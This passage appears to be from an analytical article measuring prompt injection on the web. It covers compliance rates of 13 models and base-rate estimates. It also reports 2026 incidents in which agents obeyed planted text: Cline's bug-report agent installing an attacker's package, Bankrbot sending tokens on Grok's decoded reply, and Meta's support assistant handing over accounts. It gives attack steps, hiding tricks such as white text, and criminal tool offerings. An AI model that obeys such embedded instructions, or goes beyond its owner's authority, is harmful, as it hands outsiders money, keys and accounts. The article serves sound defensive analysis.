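Most of the instructions were not new. The Internet Archive had saved about 8,600 of the affected Common Crawl pages a year earlier, and 66% of those already contained a planted instruction.

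### Do models obey them?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers then read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead.

| Format of the page | Instructions followed | Trials that failed with an error |
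|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the code behind the page | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's complete response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, while the other groups of models averaged between 2.4% and 3.4%. Website owners hide most of these instructions from human visitors, for example by using white text on a white background. The page's code indicates that the text is hidden, but once the page is converted to plain text, the instructions look like any other sentence.

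The low rates in the last two rows are partly misleading, because many of those pages were too long for the model to process, and failing to answer isn't the same as resisting an attack. The plain-text rate may also be too low. About half of all the instructions in the study were in headers, technical information that a server sends along with the page. Converting a page to plain text would have removed any sampled instruction in a header, so the model would never have seen it.

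In six trials, the model warned about the planted instruction but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German. The results were harmless and the models had no tools, so the trials don't show whether an agent would have deleted files or sent money.

### Google's search

Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026, also based on Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the intent behind each match, and checked the results by hand. They mostly found pranks, attempts to deter AI visitors, and businesses trying to get AI assistants to recommend them. One website sent AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading.

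Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete all the files on a user's computer. The researchers thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and unlikely to work. They saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year. But Google gives no absolute numbers, so cases could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Each snapshot of the archive also contains different pages, which could account for some of the change. Google's conclusions broadly agree with those of Khodayari and colleagues, but both groups searched the same archive for similar phrases, so they would tend to miss the same attacks.

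### A base rate for web pages

Only the Common Crawl part of Khodayari and colleagues' data is suitable for a base rate, because they chose the other pages for containing suspicious phrases. In that part, 9,676 pages had a planted instruction:

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 per million

An agent that reads 100 random pages a day would meet one about every 1,240 days, or roughly three and a half years. A million such agents would together meet about 800 a day.

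Most of these instructions don't threaten the agent's user, so the next table also gives narrower counts. The counts in the two lower rows are slightly too high because they include pages from the other two search engines.

| Instructions counted | Pages per million | One agent meets one every | A million agents meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 3.4 years | 800 a day |
| Promotion, harmful commands and theft | 1.2 | 23 years | 120 a day |
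| Harmful commands and theft only | 0.13 | 220 years | 13 a day |

If agents complied with 3.9% of the harmful commands and attempts at theft, about one attack would succeed every two days across a million agents. The owner of a single agent could ignore that risk, but it would matter to a company that runs all one million.

### Why this rate can mislead

An agent that mostly visits well-known sites should encounter fewer planted instructions than calculated, because people don't send agents to random pages. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions on the 10,000 most popular websites and much higher rates beyond the top 100,000. But even among popular websites, the rate was higher for some kinds, including job boards and shops.

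The 9,676 affected pages are also concentrated on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. Most agents would therefore encounter none, but an agent that regularly uses an affected job board could encounter one every day.

Criminals can also draw agents to their pages. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns that combined hidden instructions with tricks to raise the page in search results. An agent that searches for help with a coding error is much more likely to land on such a page than the average for the whole web implies.

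A search for known phrases is also best at finding clumsy attacks. It would probably have missed the carefully worded EchoLeak email. The low sophistication that Google reports may partly result from this method. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for similar reasons, and note that it may miss disguised instructions and those in other languages.

Neither search covers messages sent to a chosen victim. Common Crawl contains no private email, calendar invitations or shared files, and little social media. A company whose assistant reads messages from strangers can't use 8 per million to estimate its own risk. It would have to count the suspicious messages in its own inboxes.

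### Agents that outsiders have turned against their owners

Three cases from 2026 go beyond attempts. In each, an outsider used an AI agent to take money or control from somebody else.

**Cline.** The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, added an agent to their project on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2025 to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan explains how an attacker could exploit this:

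1. The attacker files a bug report whose title tells the agent to install a certain package.
2. The agent installs it, and the package runs the attacker's code.
3. That code fills GitHub's temporary storage with junk until GitHub deletes the older files, then puts altered files in their place.
4. An automated job that publishes a new version of Cline every night loads the altered files, which steal the keys for publishing Cline's software.

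Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and received no useful reply, so he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong key for npm, a service that distributes software packages. On 17 February somebody used the remaining key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though one developer can account for several.

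Cline calls the addition benign, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker changed nothing else. But the developers hadn't agreed to install it, and the attacker could have used the same key to publish malware.

The key was certainly stolen, but how the attacker first got in is less certain. Khan thought the bug-report agent was the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to bug report 8904, which had an instruction planted in its title. Khan also found signs that somebody had tampered with the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, before he made the flaw public. So publication alone can't explain the attack, and a response to his first report of the flaw might have prevented it.

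In May 2026 an attacker stole cryptocurrency from a wallet that belonged to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the attack from posts and transaction records. The attacker apparently posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to decode it. Grok's public reply contained a plain-English order to Bankrbot, an agent that makes payments, and Bankrbot carried it out, sending tokens worth about $155,000 to $200,000.

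Bankrbot's developer said 80% of the money had come back. If the attacker kept the rest, the loss was $31,000 to $40,000. The transfer is on the public record, but the original message has disappeared, so the account of the Morse code depends on other people's descriptions.

An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored everything Grok wrote, to prevent this kind of attack. The developer lost that protection when rewriting the software. CryptoSlate points out that a spending limit or a list of approved recipients could have reduced or stopped the theft. Either safeguard would have worked even if both models had misinterpreted their input.

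At the end of May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to add a new email address to them. The assistant sent a verification code to the attackers' address, which let them reset the password. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Security Affairs' *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* reports that TechCrunch confirmed a code had reached the mailbox shown in the attackers' video. Meta said it had fixed the flaw. It is unclear how many people lost control of their accounts.

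The software developer Simon Willison doubts that this was even prompt injection. He writes on his blog (2026) that Meta gave a chatbot the power to skip the whole account recovery process, and somebody asked it to. That description is fair, because the attacker was the user and no hidden text overrode the user's request. The case still belongs in a count of attacks on agents, since the account owners lost just as much as they would have from a more sophisticated attack.

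### What three cases can tell us

These three cases aren't enough to estimate how often agents are attacked, because nobody knows how many agents were exposed to similar attacks. They were also unusually easy for the public to notice, since anyone can inspect a cryptocurrency transfer or an npm package, and the defaced accounts belonged to famous institutions. If a planted email made a company's assistant send out a customer list, there might be no public sign of it.

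The attacks in all three cases were worthwhile because a stranger could send text to an agent that could run code, move money or change an account, and because the attacker didn't have to calculate anything about the model.

### Attempts without a known victim

The two campaigns Zscaler described were real attempts by criminals, but Mascellino reports no agent that was fooled by them outside the company's own tests. One page posed as software documentation. In hidden text, the criminals told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, and the agent made the payment with four of them.

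The other page impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Two of the 26 models treated it as genuine when they had nothing to compare it with, but neither did when Zscaler also gave them the real site. An agent that checks a second source may therefore avoid some attacks without any special training.

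Criminals have started to sell tools for such attacks. In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint found advertisements on underground forums for software that plants instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, from about $150 a month. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes an invitation that appears in the victim's calendar before they accept it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings would read the instruction without the victim doing anything.

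An advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone buys it, and Proofpoint doubts whether an agent would follow one of the PDFs it examined. But a small fraud could cover the tool's price. A criminal using the $3 licence scam would need 50 payments a month, or about 325 visits from agents if four in 26 paid, as in Zscaler's test. Real agents would probably pay less often, since many have no access to money.

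Proofpoint says that most reports about prompt injection come from research, and that attackers have changed their habits less than many security leaders expected. It says this is because tricking people still works very well. Criminals do sometimes target models that stand between them and their human victims. Proofpoint cites Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes a scam page with hidden text meant to get automated reviewers to approve its advertisements.

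Researchers' demonstrations are much more numerous, but they belong in a separate count. In April 2026, for example, the security company Blue41 sent €0.02 to a customer of the online bank Bunq, with an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could show the customer a convincing phishing message, according to Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Blue41 carried out the test with the bank, so it isn't evidence of how often criminals try this. It does show that an attacker can reach an agent through payment descriptions, which no search of the web would cover.

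One of the July demonstrations that Constantin describes used a fake mouse click instead of planted text. Anthropic's browser extension for Claude waited for the user to click before it began certain tasks, but it didn't check that the click was real. So another extension could start a task that read the user's email.

### How the makers responded

All three makers acted quickly once the damage was public. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline removed the agent and changed how it publishes packages on npm. Bankrbot's developer restored a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed to a setting that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. Meta changed its support assistant.

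A firm can sometimes save money by waiting to see which attack comes first, but that doesn't excuse Cline. Its maintainers already had a report describing the flaw, and they could have switched off the agent at almost no cost while they investigated. They would have learned nothing new by waiting for an attack. Bankrbot's developer had even less reason to wait, having already built the defence once.

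Fixing one route may also leave others open. Schneier (*Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, 2026) argues that Meta has probably blocked this trick, but that there are many others and no way to block them all at once. He concludes that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for the job. Willison similarly advises against letting a support bot hand over an account in one step. If a human or an ordinary program had to verify the owner first, a new way of persuading the chatbot would help an attacker much less.

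### Do developers check what their agents do?

Users can also stop an attack, because many agents ask for permission before they act. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers who use AI coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

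The second figure is more worrying for prompt injection. An agent usually has to go online to read an attacker's page and to send out stolen data. Developers therefore give the least attention to the type of action that many attacks depend on.

Developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote weren't much more careful about permissions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing code can't replace reviewing actions, because a command that copies a password to another computer may leave no trace in the finished program.

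Of the 201 developers who answered a question about security and privacy, 147 (73%) knew of at least one incident or worrying practice involving agents. Yet 70% of these 147 often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Their odds of doing so were still about 2.8 times as high after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because people who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

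That doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless. The question also covered worrying practices, such as an agent writing passwords into code, and developers who give their agents more freedom probably see more of these firsthand. Some may also have seen problems that did little damage and reasonably concluded that they could tolerate them.

The figures have other limits. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. The answers are self-reported and may not match what developers do. People also interpret "close review" differently, and a glance at a familiar command may be an adequate review.

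### Neglect, or a fair price for convenience?

In the same survey, 83% of the developers said agents had reduced their workload, a large benefit to weigh against the risk. But 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding, and approving agents' actions more carefully would add to that burden.

Suppose again that one in 100,000 of the actions an employee approves is malicious. If a proper check takes ten seconds and the employee's time costs $60 an hour, finding one malicious action takes about 278 hours and costs $16,700. The checks are worthwhile only if that action would have done more than $16,700 of damage. For an agent that works on a hobby project, it is reasonable to approve actions without a close look.

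Checking only the dangerous actions is far cheaper. Suppose one action in 20 involves passwords, payments or commands that are hard to undo, and every malicious action is among them. Finding one malicious action then takes 5,000 checks and costs about $830. The developers in the survey are already more careful with such actions, since fewer of them approve requests to read sensitive files without checking. But a fifth still do so often, and the convenience seems unlikely to justify that when a check takes ten seconds.

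Developers could also limit what an agent can do, which doesn't require constant attention. Of those surveyed, 53% restricted their agents' access, but only 20% kept or checked a log of what the agents had done. Without a log, a developer who approved a malicious command may never find out, and will have one more reason to think that approving quickly is safe. Developers who gave their agents more freedom were no more likely to use these safeguards. Many developers would apparently welcome better ones. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, over half of the responses called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes.

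The trade is also less fair when somebody else bears the loss. Cline's maintainers avoided the work of sorting bug reports, but the people who downloaded the altered version got software they hadn't asked for. Of the developers surveyed, 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other developers did.
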